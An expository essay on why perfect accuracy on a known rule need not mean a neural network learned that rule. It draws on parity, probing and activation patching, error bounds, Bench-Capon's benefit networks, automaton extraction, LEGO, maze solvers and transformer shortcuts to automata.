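# When perfect accuracy on a known rule does not mean the model learned that rule

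## What it means for a network to have learned a rule

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are normally set by training rather than chosen by engineers. Training starts with random weights. It then compares the network's outputs on examples with the correct ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps thousands or millions of times.

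The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes new ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. The two designs that matter most here are recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a set of activations from each step to the next as a memory. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in all the symbols at once, and at every layer each position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. A recurrent network therefore takes more steps on a longer input, while an ordinary transformer makes one pass through a fixed number of layers however long the input is.

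Researchers often write down a rule (a known rule), use it to label examples, then train a network on some of those examples and test it on others. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. The test distribution is the source of the test examples, and the two are often the same. When the network gets every test example right, it is natural to write that it "learned addition" or "learned to sort". That can mean three different things, some much stronger than others.

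### Three grades of agreement

Sample agreement, the weakest claim, means that the network gives the rule's answer on every tested input. Functional equivalence means that it does so on every possible input. Algorithmic agreement also requires the network to reach its answers through the rule's intermediate steps.

A test score directly measures only how often a network's outputs match the rule's on the tested inputs, and any further claim about what the network learned is an inference. Saying that the network follows the same algorithm as the rule also assumes that the rule has steps. Addition, understood as the full list of correct sums, has none, so an experimenter who says a network learned "the addition algorithm" has to specify which algorithm.

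Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw much the same distinctions under other names in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its stages also match the network's activations layer by layer. Their definition is relative to a distribution of inputs, which is sensible because a network could follow the rule's steps on ordinary inputs and do something else on rare ones.

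In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, on textbook algorithms and compared them with networks whose weights were compiled directly from the same algorithms. Across their experiments, they found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and how faithfully it followed the algorithm. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, networks trained only on inputs and final answers averaged 98.7% accuracy, and the best run reached 100%. Yet the learned networks' attention patterns resembled those of the compiled version only slightly in the early steps and then diverged. Attention patterns are an imperfect proxy for faithfulness, because a surprising amount of the computation happened in the final decoding layers, and a step missing from the attention could be happening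 elsewhere.

### The parity of five bits

A smaller example helps distinguish the grades. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are at least three ways to find the parity of a five-bit string. The first is to start with a 0 and flip it for every one in the string. The second is to count the ones and take the remainder after division by 2. The third is to store the answers for all 32 possible strings and look them up.

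| Procedure | Intermediate values on 10110 | Answer | On the six-bit string 111111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a running bit | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, which is correct |
| Count, then take the remainder | 3 | 1 | Correct only if the remainder step covers a count of 6 |
| Look up the string | None | 1 | No entry |

The three procedures are functionally equivalent on five-bit strings. If a network is correct on all 32 strings, it computes parity at this length, but its accuracy doesn't show which procedure it uses. If the known rule is the running bit, a network that counts is functionally equivalent to that rule without algorithmic agreement.

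Longer strings can distinguish the running-bit program for parity from the counting program. *ALTA* (2024), which introduces a language for writing programs that a compiler turns into transformer weights, contains both. In its smallest form, the counting program stores the remainder for each count separately, so it needs more rules when the training strings contain more ones, and it has no answer for counts above the stored range. The running-bit program handles one position per layer, so *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) used 42 layers for strings of up to 40 bits. Needing this many layers may make a transformer more likely to learn counting instead, and the transformers trained for *ALTA* behaved in a way consistent with counting.

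The other option is to look inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which describes attaching linear classifiers to every layer without affecting the network's training. To look for the running bit, a researcher would record activations on many strings and train a probe to predict the parity of the first three bits.

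If a probe can recover a quantity from a network's activations, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. The probe may also compute the quantity itself. If a layer holds only a copy of the five input bits, a probe with its own hidden layer can work out the parity of the first three, and a researcher could mistake the probe's computation for the network's. A linear probe cannot do this, because no weighted sum of three bits with a threshold gives their parity. If a probe fails, the quantity may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

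Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations, writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on a different input, and observes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for the technique, including interchange intervention and causal tracing.

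Take the strings 10110 and 10010. After three positions the running bit is 0 for the first string and 1 for the second, and the remaining two bits, 1 and 0, are the same in both. If the network works by flipping a running bit, copying the activation that holds this bit from the run on 10010 into the run on 10110 should change the output from 1 to 0, because the remaining bits flip the copied 1 to 0 and then leave it there. A network that adds up all five bits in one operation has no such activation. It has a total, which responds differently to patching. Replacing a total of 3 with 2 changes the answer, but replacing it with 1 does not. Whether such experiments rule out all but one algorithm is the problem of identifiability, on which there are formal results.

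### Two senses of "shortcut"

Researchers use "shortcut" in two senses, and parity can illustrate both. In one sense, a shortcut is a way to get the right answers without following the rule's steps. Counting the ones instead of updating a running bit is a shortcut in this sense, and it gives the right answer for every five-bit string.

In the other sense, which is more common in work on benchmarks, a shortcut is correct only on the training distribution. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score well by relying on features that predict the label in the benchmark but have no causal role in the task. Suppose an experimenter happens to train only on the 16 five-bit strings whose first four bits contain an even number of ones. The parity of each of these strings equals its last bit, so a network that copies the last bit would score perfectly on them but get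 the other 16 strings wrong.

A shortcut that matches the rule on every input doesn't reduce accuracy, and it matters only to someone who makes claims about the network's steps. If the shortcut matches the rule only on the training distribution, the network has learned a wrong function, and the test has not yet included inputs that reveal the error.

### What an error-free test establishes

Testers can check a network on every five-bit string in 32 runs. If they test only 24 of the strings and the network gets them all right, there are still 2⁸ = 256 ways it could answer the other eight, and only one of them matches parity. At 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, so testers have to sample.

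Suppose a network's answers differ from the rule's on a fraction *d* of the distribution from which the tester draws inputs. The network answers one random input correctly with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent inputs all correctly with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For example, a network that is wrong on one in 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 10,000 inputs.

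The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate. Setting (1 − *d*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *d*) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − *d*) is close to −*d* when *d* is small, *d* is about 3/*n*. Zero errors in *n* tests therefore bound the error rate at roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would produce at least one error in at least 95% of such sets of *n* tests. For ten thousand tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. More tests lower the bound, but it never reaches zero, so random sampling alone cannot establish functional equivalence, which requires a complete check or a proof.

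The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, which is usually the more serious limit. For example, a network might find the parity of 100-bit strings by counting the ones, but have a remainder step that gives the wrong answer for counts below 20 or above 80. Random strings usually have around 50 ones, and fewer than three in ten billion have counts that trigger the fault, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A single test on the string of 100 zeros would reveal it.

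Trained networks fail in this way. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks for depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes before backing up, scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes they had trained on but averaged 11.8% on the benchmark's test of larger ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found the same with addition. Every model they plotted had near-perfect accuracy up to the longest numbers in its training and collapsed beyond them. They also examined six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues accept that a system might know the rule and still run out of memory or numerical precision on long inputs, but they expect that to cause a gradual decline, and the accuracy they measured fell abruptly.

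### Older versions of the problem

Philosophers worked on this problem before there were networks to test. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that beliefs face experience only as a connected web, so a failed prediction, like the failed probe described above, does not settle which belief to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this from a second problem, in which the same evidence supports several rival theories equally well. Nelson Goodman illustrated the second problem with "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Every green thing examined before that date fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Saul Kripke's 1982 example is "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following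 and Intentionality* (2022) describes how Kripke's sceptic considers a person who has never added numbers that large, and asks what fact about them makes 125, and not 5, the answer that fits what they meant by "68 + 57". Goodman's and Kripke's examples concern rival functions, but a single function can also be computed by different algorithms, a distinction the vision scientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982). He pointed out that we can establish that a supermarket cash register performs addition without knowing how it represents numbers or carries digits, for which there are usually several workable schemes. Marr also noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used this to reject his own first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes.

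A trained network is easier to study than any of these because a researcher can read its weights, alter them and repeat any run exactly. Kripke's sceptic holds that no fact about the speaker settles which rule they were following. But a network's weights do settle what it outputs for "68 + 57", and anyone can run it to check. Researchers still don't know how it behaves on inputs nobody has run, or what algorithm it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the second problem in Marr's terms, saying that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, the bottom level, but not the algorithm above it.

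Finite evidence can also settle more than the sceptic's examples suggest, if one knows enough about the learner. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves results in both directions. If a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, then for every training size there is another learner that behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on some longer one, as in the quus example. But a learner that has finitely many internal states and can only check whether two things are the same meets a finite number of situations. For a given procedure it meets them all early, by length 2 for reversing a string and by length 9 for binary addition. If such a learner matches the procedure on every input up to that length, including the intermediate moves and stored records, it matches it on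 every input its memory can hold. Checking answers alone takes far more experience, because the answers have to rule out every other rule the learner could have adopted.

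## Networks with perfect test scores that compute a different function

A network can learn a rule that omits one of the intended rule's conditions and still answer almost every example correctly. Training on those examples does little to correct the omission, and testing on similar examples does little to reveal it.

### A welfare rule with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, demonstrated this with a fictional benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies by meeting all six of these conditions:

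1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or at least 65 if a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

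The conditions depend on 12 facts about the claimant, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, he designed 200 ineligible cases to fail it and filled in the other facts at random. He then trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). They scored between 98.75% and 99.25% on 2,000 new cases of the same kind.

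To see what the networks had learned, Bench-Capon built cases that met five of the conditions and varied the facts behind the sixth. All three networks approved claimants at every distance from the hospital, for both in-patients and out-patients. Two of them also approved claimants of every age. The third, which had the lowest test score, took some account of age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five.

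The networks scored highly because most of the ineligible cases Bench-Capon generated failed several conditions at once, so a network could reject them without checking all six. A network that checks only conditions 2 to 5 correctly classifies the 1,200 eligible cases and the 800 ineligible cases that fail one of those four by design. The remaining 400 fail condition 1 or 6 by design. He assumed that in these cases conditions 2 to 5 each fail by chance half the time, so all four hold in 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 cases. The network wrongly accepts those 25, which gives it an accuracy of 98.96% on the 2,400 cases.

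In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. With the ranges they used for the random facts, only about 1.4% of claimants meet all four conditions by chance, so a network that ignores age and distance would score about 99.8%. They also used Bench-Capon's second kind of training set, in which every ineligible case fails exactly one condition. The table gives their average results over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer.

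| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test where ineligible cases fail one condition | Test of age condition | Test of distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half of the cases in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approves everyone scores 50%. With 50,000 training cases, the two networks differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the ordinary test, but by more than 30 on each single-condition test. The networks were able to learn both conditions, since they scored about 98% or better on both single-condition tests when Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance alone and removed the irrelevant facts.

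Steging and colleagues got a similar result with a real rule from Dutch tort law, which sets five conditions for a duty to repair damage. They expressed the conditions in ten yes-or-no facts, making 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98–99% on ordinary tests. But of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 failed one particular condition and no other, so a training set of 500, half of them without a duty, would contain about four such cases. The network with three hidden layers misclassified most of the 16 as having a duty to repair.

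### Extracting an automaton to find the errors

Bench-Capon could expose the missing conditions because he knew which ones to vary. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, automated the search for errors in recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. Their method builds a finite automaton. This is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The running-bit procedure for parity is an automaton with two states. The language of an automaton or network is the set of strings it accepts.

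The method uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, with the trained network supplying the answers:

1. Run the network on selected short strings and record which ones it accepts. These runs are membership queries.
2. Propose the smallest automaton that fits the answers, by giving two strings the same state unless some ending tried so far makes the network accept one and reject the other.
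3. Search for a counterexample, a string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree.
4. Use the counterexample to find a new ending that separates strings the automaton had treated alike, and return to the first step. If the search finds no counterexample, stop.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates the algorithm with the language of strings that contain an even number of `a`'s and an even number of `b`'s. The example starts with the empty string, which is in the language, and `a`, which is not, so they need different states. The strings `b` and `ab` are also outside the language, so the first automaton puts them in the same state as `a`. This automaton rejects `bb`, which is in the language, so `bb` is a counterexample. It shows that `a` and `b` need separate states, because adding `b` to `a` gives a string outside the language, while adding `b` to `b` gives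 one inside it. The next automaton wrongly accepts `aba`. Correcting that error separates `ab` from `a` and brings the total to the four states the language requires, one for each combination of odd and even counts.

The third step is the hard one because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible activations into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. They start with a single region and explore this automaton and the proposed one side by side. When the two conflict, they run the network on the strings involved. If the network's answer differs from the proposed automaton's, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, a region contains activations that lead to different answers, so they split it and resume the search.

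Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, but finding none doesn't prove that the two match. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) requires the source of answers to return only genuine counterexamples, and separately assumes that it confirms only correct automata. Weiss and colleagues' search meets the first condition but doesn't guarantee the second.

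### Perfect scores on strings

One of the networks Weiss and colleagues examined had scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The target language was every string made up of one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to one or more 5s, with any number of lowercase letters anywhere among them. Within 9.5 seconds, the algorithm proposed an automaton for exactly this language. After another 85 seconds, it found that the network also accepts aca11, which is not in the language because it has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

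The network also accepts blw11 and pgl11 but rejects dnm11 and bzm11, so its errors don't follow a simple rule such as accepting any letters followed by 11. An automaton with seven states can recognize the target language, but after 400 seconds the automaton extracted from the network had 118 states and the search had not finished.

The second case is balanced parentheses. The target language was every string of lowercase letters and parentheses in which each opening parenthesis pairs with its own later closing parenthesis and none is left unpaired. The network had scored 100% on a training set of about 44,700 strings, whose balanced examples were nested up to 11 levels deep. Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling, giving each 400 seconds.

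| Counterexample | Found by their search | Found by random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two closing parentheses, in 1.1 seconds | The same string, in 0.4 seconds |
| Second | One pair inside another, in 1.2 seconds | (()i)ma, in 32.6 seconds |
| Third to eighth | Balanced strings of increasing depth, in 2.1 to 9.2 seconds each | None |
| Ninth | An unbalanced string that the network accepts, in 10.7 seconds | None |
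| Tenth | A deeply nested string containing letters, in 8.3 seconds | None |

The early counterexamples revealed limits in the proposed automata, not errors by the network. Each automaton handled nesting only to a limited depth, and the next counterexample was a more deeply nested balanced string that the network classified correctly. The ninth counterexample was an error by the network, and the next automaton no longer described balanced parentheses to any fixed depth.

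Weiss and colleagues attribute this error to overfitting to random peculiarities of the training data. Their way of making negative examples probably contributed. For languages whose members rarely turn up at random, they wrote a function to generate members, then altered up to nine characters to make non-members. Such a set contains many near misses but few strings that are wrong in other ways. Among random five-symbol strings over the counting network's alphabet, only about one in 1,600 consists of three letters followed by "11". The test sets came from the same distributions as the training sets, and even on those distributions, 2,000 correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.15%, by the 3/*n* bound.

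Some networks did learn the target language. In a separate set of 54 experiments on randomly generated automata with five or ten states, 36 extractions finished with exactly that language. Most of the other extractions ran out of time, which does not by itself show that the network was wrong.

Extraction can also miss errors when it examines too few kinds of string. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, adapted it to transformers and to languages with nesting, which in general need a grammar instead of a finite automaton. The earlier method they built on assumes that the network rejects every string with unmatched brackets, and never runs it on one. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, this method produced exactly the right grammar. When da Silva and Yovine ran the network on ill-matched strings as well, it accepted 9,535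 of the 12,001 they tried, so the grammar described the network only on strings whose brackets matched. The algorithm chose the 12,001 strings during its search, so the proportion is not an error rate, and the paper gives no test score for the network.

### Counting minus signs in LEGO

A network can also learn a shortcut that gives the right answer on every example its training data could contain. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, studied this with a task they named LEGO, for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each input is a list of assignments in random order, such as:

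a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

The network must give the value of every variable, either 1 or −1. The intended procedure follows the chain from a = 1 to b = −1, then c = −1, then d = 1. A quicker way to find d is to count the minus signs in the list. Only d appears once, so it is the end of the chain, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two, so d is 1.

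Counting works because every training example is a single unbranched chain with no repeated clause, so every minus sign lies on the path to the last variable. Zhang and colleagues list four changes to the input that break it:

| Change | Example | Correct answer | Answer from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause appears twice | a = +1; b = −a; b = −a | b = −1 | 1 |
| An extra clause gives the same value by another route | a = +1; b = a; c = −a; c = −b | c = −1 | 1 |
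| Two chains share a starting variable | a = +1; b = −a; c = −a | b = −1, c = −1 | 1 for both |
| Two chains are separate | a = +1; b = +1; c = −a; d = −b | c = −1, d = −1 | 1 for both |

In the first two examples, the last variable also appears twice, so a network could no longer recognise it as the one that appears only once. These failures are deduced from the shortcut rather than observed by testing a trained network on the altered inputs.

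Evidence that networks use the shortcut comes from the order in which they learn the variables. Zhang and colleagues trained two transformer designs, BERT and ALBERT, from random weights on chains of 12 variables. Accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others, which would be odd for a network that follows the chain. It later fell, then rose again with the others. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the networks abandoning the shortcut for a method that works on all 12 variables, so a perfect final score here does not necessarily mean the networks still use the shortcut.

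They then gave the networks the correct answers for only the first five variables and the last. These networks did worse on the variables in between than networks trained on the first five alone, despite the extra information. The early shortcut had apparently made the chain harder to learn. BERT and ALBERT models pretrained on ordinary text didn't show the early rise in accuracy on the last variable.

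Changing the operations can also remove the shortcut. The order of multiplications by −1 doesn't affect the result, so counting them is enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with the six symmetries of a triangle, where order matters and counting no longer gives the answer. Networks starting from random weights had trouble fitting even the training examples.

### Mazes that differ in something other than size

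Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested whether success on much larger problems than those in training shows that a network has learned a general method. They used two networks from 2022 that draw the shortest path through a picture of a maze. DT-Net is a recurrent network that applies the same layers repeatedly. PI-Net does too, but its training encourages it to settle on the same result from any initial state. Both can run for more steps on a larger maze.

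The networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes and solved every test maze of that size. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net also solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, while PI-Net's accuracy fell above 59 × 59. But none of the training mazes had loops, so only one path led from start to finish, and the start was always a dead end with a single open neighbour.

Changing either feature caused errors even in mazes of the original size. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Running the networks for longer did not help. When the researchers added loops, both networks' accuracy fell steeply.

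DT-Net's answers on mazes with loops suggest that it computes the result of filling in dead ends. In a maze without loops, repeatedly filling in every dead end other than the start and finish leaves only the path between them. A loop has no dead end, so this procedure leaves it in the answer, and DT-Net does too. On 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

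DT-Net's agreement with dead-end filling is also a test score, so it does not prove that the network learned dead-end filling. When the start has several neighbours, dead-end filling still works, but DT-Net often fails. DT-Net therefore computes neither the shortest path nor dead-end filling, although it agrees with both on the kind of maze it trained on. Knutson and colleagues found that these failures became more frequent as the number of neighbours increased, but they found no other clear pattern.

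Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Even a small proportion of loops greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes. The networks' answers also no longer resembled those of any algorithm the researchers could identify.

### A network that learns new rules from examples

A similar problem arises when the task is to infer a rule. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a transformer that reads a few phrases in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured discs that shows its meaning, and then translates a new phrase. Some words name a colour, and others name an operation, such as repeating the preceding disc three times. Lake and Baroni reported that their best version was "perfectly systematic".

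Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the original example phrases but generated 100 new ones to translate. They tested each new phrase with every assignment of words to colours, which should not affect accuracy. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. One phrase from the original test uses the same colour word three times. Replacing the first occurrence with another colour word reduced accuracy to 46%, or to 70% if a second way of grouping the words also counts as correct.

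The training data explain another group of failures. Every operation in training produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat twice" or "repeat eight times", though it was less reliable on longer outputs. It couldn't learn one that meant "repeat once" or "repeat nine times", even when the correct translation was among the examples and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operation that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though its training included both shorter and longer repetitions.

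## Correct simulation of step-by-step rules by parallel shortcuts

A network can also compute a rule's output exactly without following the rule's steps. Transformers often have to do this, because many rules take one step per input symbol and a transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) works out which of these rules a shallow transformer can compute, then tests what transformers learn when trained on them.

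### Rules with one step per symbol

Liu and colleagues describe such rules as semiautomata. A semiautomaton is a finite automaton without the final decision to accept or reject. It has a finite set of states, a set of input symbols, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. If qₜ is the state after t symbols and σₜ is the t-th symbol, then

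qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

For running parity, the states are 0 and 1, and δ flips the state on a 1 and leaves it unchanged on a 0. A Rubik's Cube is also a semiautomaton, with sticker arrangements as states and face turns as symbols. To simulate a semiautomaton at length T, a network must output all T states correctly for every input of that length, so simulation is functional equivalence at one length.

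A recurrent network can simulate a semiautomaton by computing the transition function δ once per symbol, but a transformer would need one layer per symbol to work step by step in this way. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T. Each network must simulate the semiautomaton without error on inputs of its length. A table of every possible input would qualify, but its size grows exponentially with T, so they look for shortcuts in which the size of each layer grows at most polynomially.

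### Combining steps in pairs

Each input symbol determines a function from states to states, and a network can combine these functions before it has computed any state. For example, suppose a ball is under one of three cups in a row, and the state is the ball's position. Symbol A swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and symbol B swaps those in positions 2 and 3. Each function can be written as three digits, which give the new position of a ball that was in position 1, 2 or 3 respectively. A is then 213 and B is 132.

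To combine A with a B that follows it, trace the ball through both swaps. From position 1 it moves to 2 and then to 3. From 2 it moves to 1 and stays there. From 3 it stays in place and then moves to 2. The combined function is 312. For the eight symbols A B A B B B B A, combining neighbours repeatedly gives:

| Round | Symbols each function covers | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 213, 132, 213, 132, 132, 132, 132, 213 |
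| 1 | 2 | 312, 312, 123, 231 |
| 2 | 4 | 231, 231 |
| 3 | 8 | 312 |

A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 3, the same result as following the eight swaps one at a time. The method works because function composition is associative, so regrouping the functions does not change the result as long as their order stays the same. Each round doubles the number of symbols a function covers, so T symbols take log₂ T rounds, rounded up. A hundred symbols take 7 rounds and a million take 20.

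The table gives only the last state. To get every state, each position combines its own function with one from an earlier position, looking back one place in the first layer, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. Position 7 covers symbols 6 and 7 after the first layer, 4 to 7 after the second, and 1 to 7 after the third. In Liu and colleagues' construction, attention fetches the two functions, and the layer's feedforward part, which processes each position separately, combines them. The construction proves that logarithmic depth is enough for every semiautomaton. The size of each layer depends on the number of states, not on T.

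Such a network outputs every state the rule passes through, but it doesn't compute each state from the one before. Its intermediate values are functions that cover stretches of the input. At length T, it computes the same function as the step-by-step rule, but with a different algorithm.

### Shortcuts of constant depth

Some semiautomata need even fewer layers. Attention can average over all earlier positions, which amounts to counting the ones, and the feedforward part can turn the count into a remainder. Liu and colleagues use this to build a one-layer transformer for parity, and for counting modulo any other number. Each input length needs its own network, because the feedforward part stores the remainder for every possible count and so grows with T. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that the minimum for parity is two layers under their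 definition of a transformer. They also give a four-layer construction in which the numbers marking each symbol's position do not depend on the length of the input.

Counters can also handle rules in which order matters. For example, suppose a runner on a circular track can either take a step or turn round. The runner's direction depends only on whether the number of turns so far is odd or even, so one counter can find the direction after each move. A second counter finds the runner's position by adding up the steps, as +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, and taking the remainder after division by the length of the track. These two counters in sequence are enough for any number of moves.

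Another useful component is a memory unit, in which each symbol either writes a new value or leaves the old one. Attention can simulate it in one layer by finding the most recent write. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every semiautomaton breaks down into simple components that feed into one another. A semiautomaton is solvable if the only components it needs are counters and memory units. Liu and colleagues prove that every solvable semiautomaton can be simulated at constant depth, which depends on the number of states but not on T. Their bound on layer size grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem shows that such networks exist but does not provide a practical design.

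The smallest exception is A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A group is a set of reversible operations in which combining any two gives another member of the set. A₅ does not break down into counters, and neither does S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects.

For semiautomata that are not solvable, a constant-depth transformer fails on long enough inputs unless TC⁰ = NC¹. These are classes of problems defined by the logic circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ allows a fixed number of layers, with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows only gates with a few inputs each, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and researchers conjecture that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. A transformer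 with constant depth, layers of polynomial size and limited numerical precision computes only functions in TC⁰. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into tracking permutations of five objects. If such a transformer could track them for inputs of every length, TC⁰ would therefore equal NC¹.

### What training finds

These theorems show which networks exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random inputs of 100 symbols and giving the correct state at every position. Each training run used at most a few million of more than 10³⁰ possible inputs, so the networks could not succeed by memorising inputs. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth averaged more than 99% accuracy across positions.

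| Task | Solvable | Fewest layers for the best run to exceed 99% | Median accuracy of the 20 runs at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a line of nine squares | Yes | 2 | 100% |
| Even permutations of four objects | Yes | 10 | 74.1% |
| All permutations of four objects | Yes | 13 | 91.0% |
| Even permutations of five objects | No | 7 | 77.2% |
| All permutations of five objects | No | 13 | 91.2% |

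Training was unstable, so the best run is a poor guide to a typical one. On parity, for example, the best two-layer network scored 99.8%, but the median was 83.0%. The depth a task needed didn't depend simply on whether it was solvable. The even permutations of five objects took fewer layers than those of four, possibly because tasks with more states give the network more informative labels. All of these tests used a single sequence length, so they can't show whether the required depth stays constant or grows logarithmically with length.

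Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks match the constructions in their proofs, but they found some resemblance in the task with a line of squares, where a move beyond either end has no effect. Their two-layer construction adds up the moves and finds the last time the position was at an end, because moves before then do not affect the current position. In trained networks, some attention was spread evenly over all earlier moves, as a sum requires, and some focused on the latest visit to an end.

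### Why parity fails on rare counts

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy fell when they tested the models on 40-bit strings with a different proportion of ones, and it fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests.

Their explanation is that the transformer counts the ones and then converts the count into a remainder, but has learned the conversion only for counts that were common in training. Random strings almost never have extreme counts, as with the faulty 100-bit counter described earlier. Fewer than one random 100-bit string in a million has a count outside 25 to 75, and counts outside 5 to 35 are similarly rare at 40 bits. When only 5% of the bits are ones, a 40-bit string contains two ones on average, and fewer than one random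 string in a billion contains two or fewer.

When Liu and colleagues grouped the test strings by count, accuracy fell as the count moved away from the usual values, as this hypothesis predicts. The errors were worse for low counts than for high ones, which the hypothesis alone does not explain. The networks were trained to give the parity at every position, so their training included many low counts near the start of a string but few near the end. They may have learned to associate low counts with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

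More recent results also suggest that transformers generalise less well to longer strings when a task depends on the remainder of a count than when it depends on the count itself. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers kept their accuracy above 96% on longer strings when deciding which of two symbols was in the majority. On parity tasks, accuracy fell to between 82% and 86% in three of the six settings.

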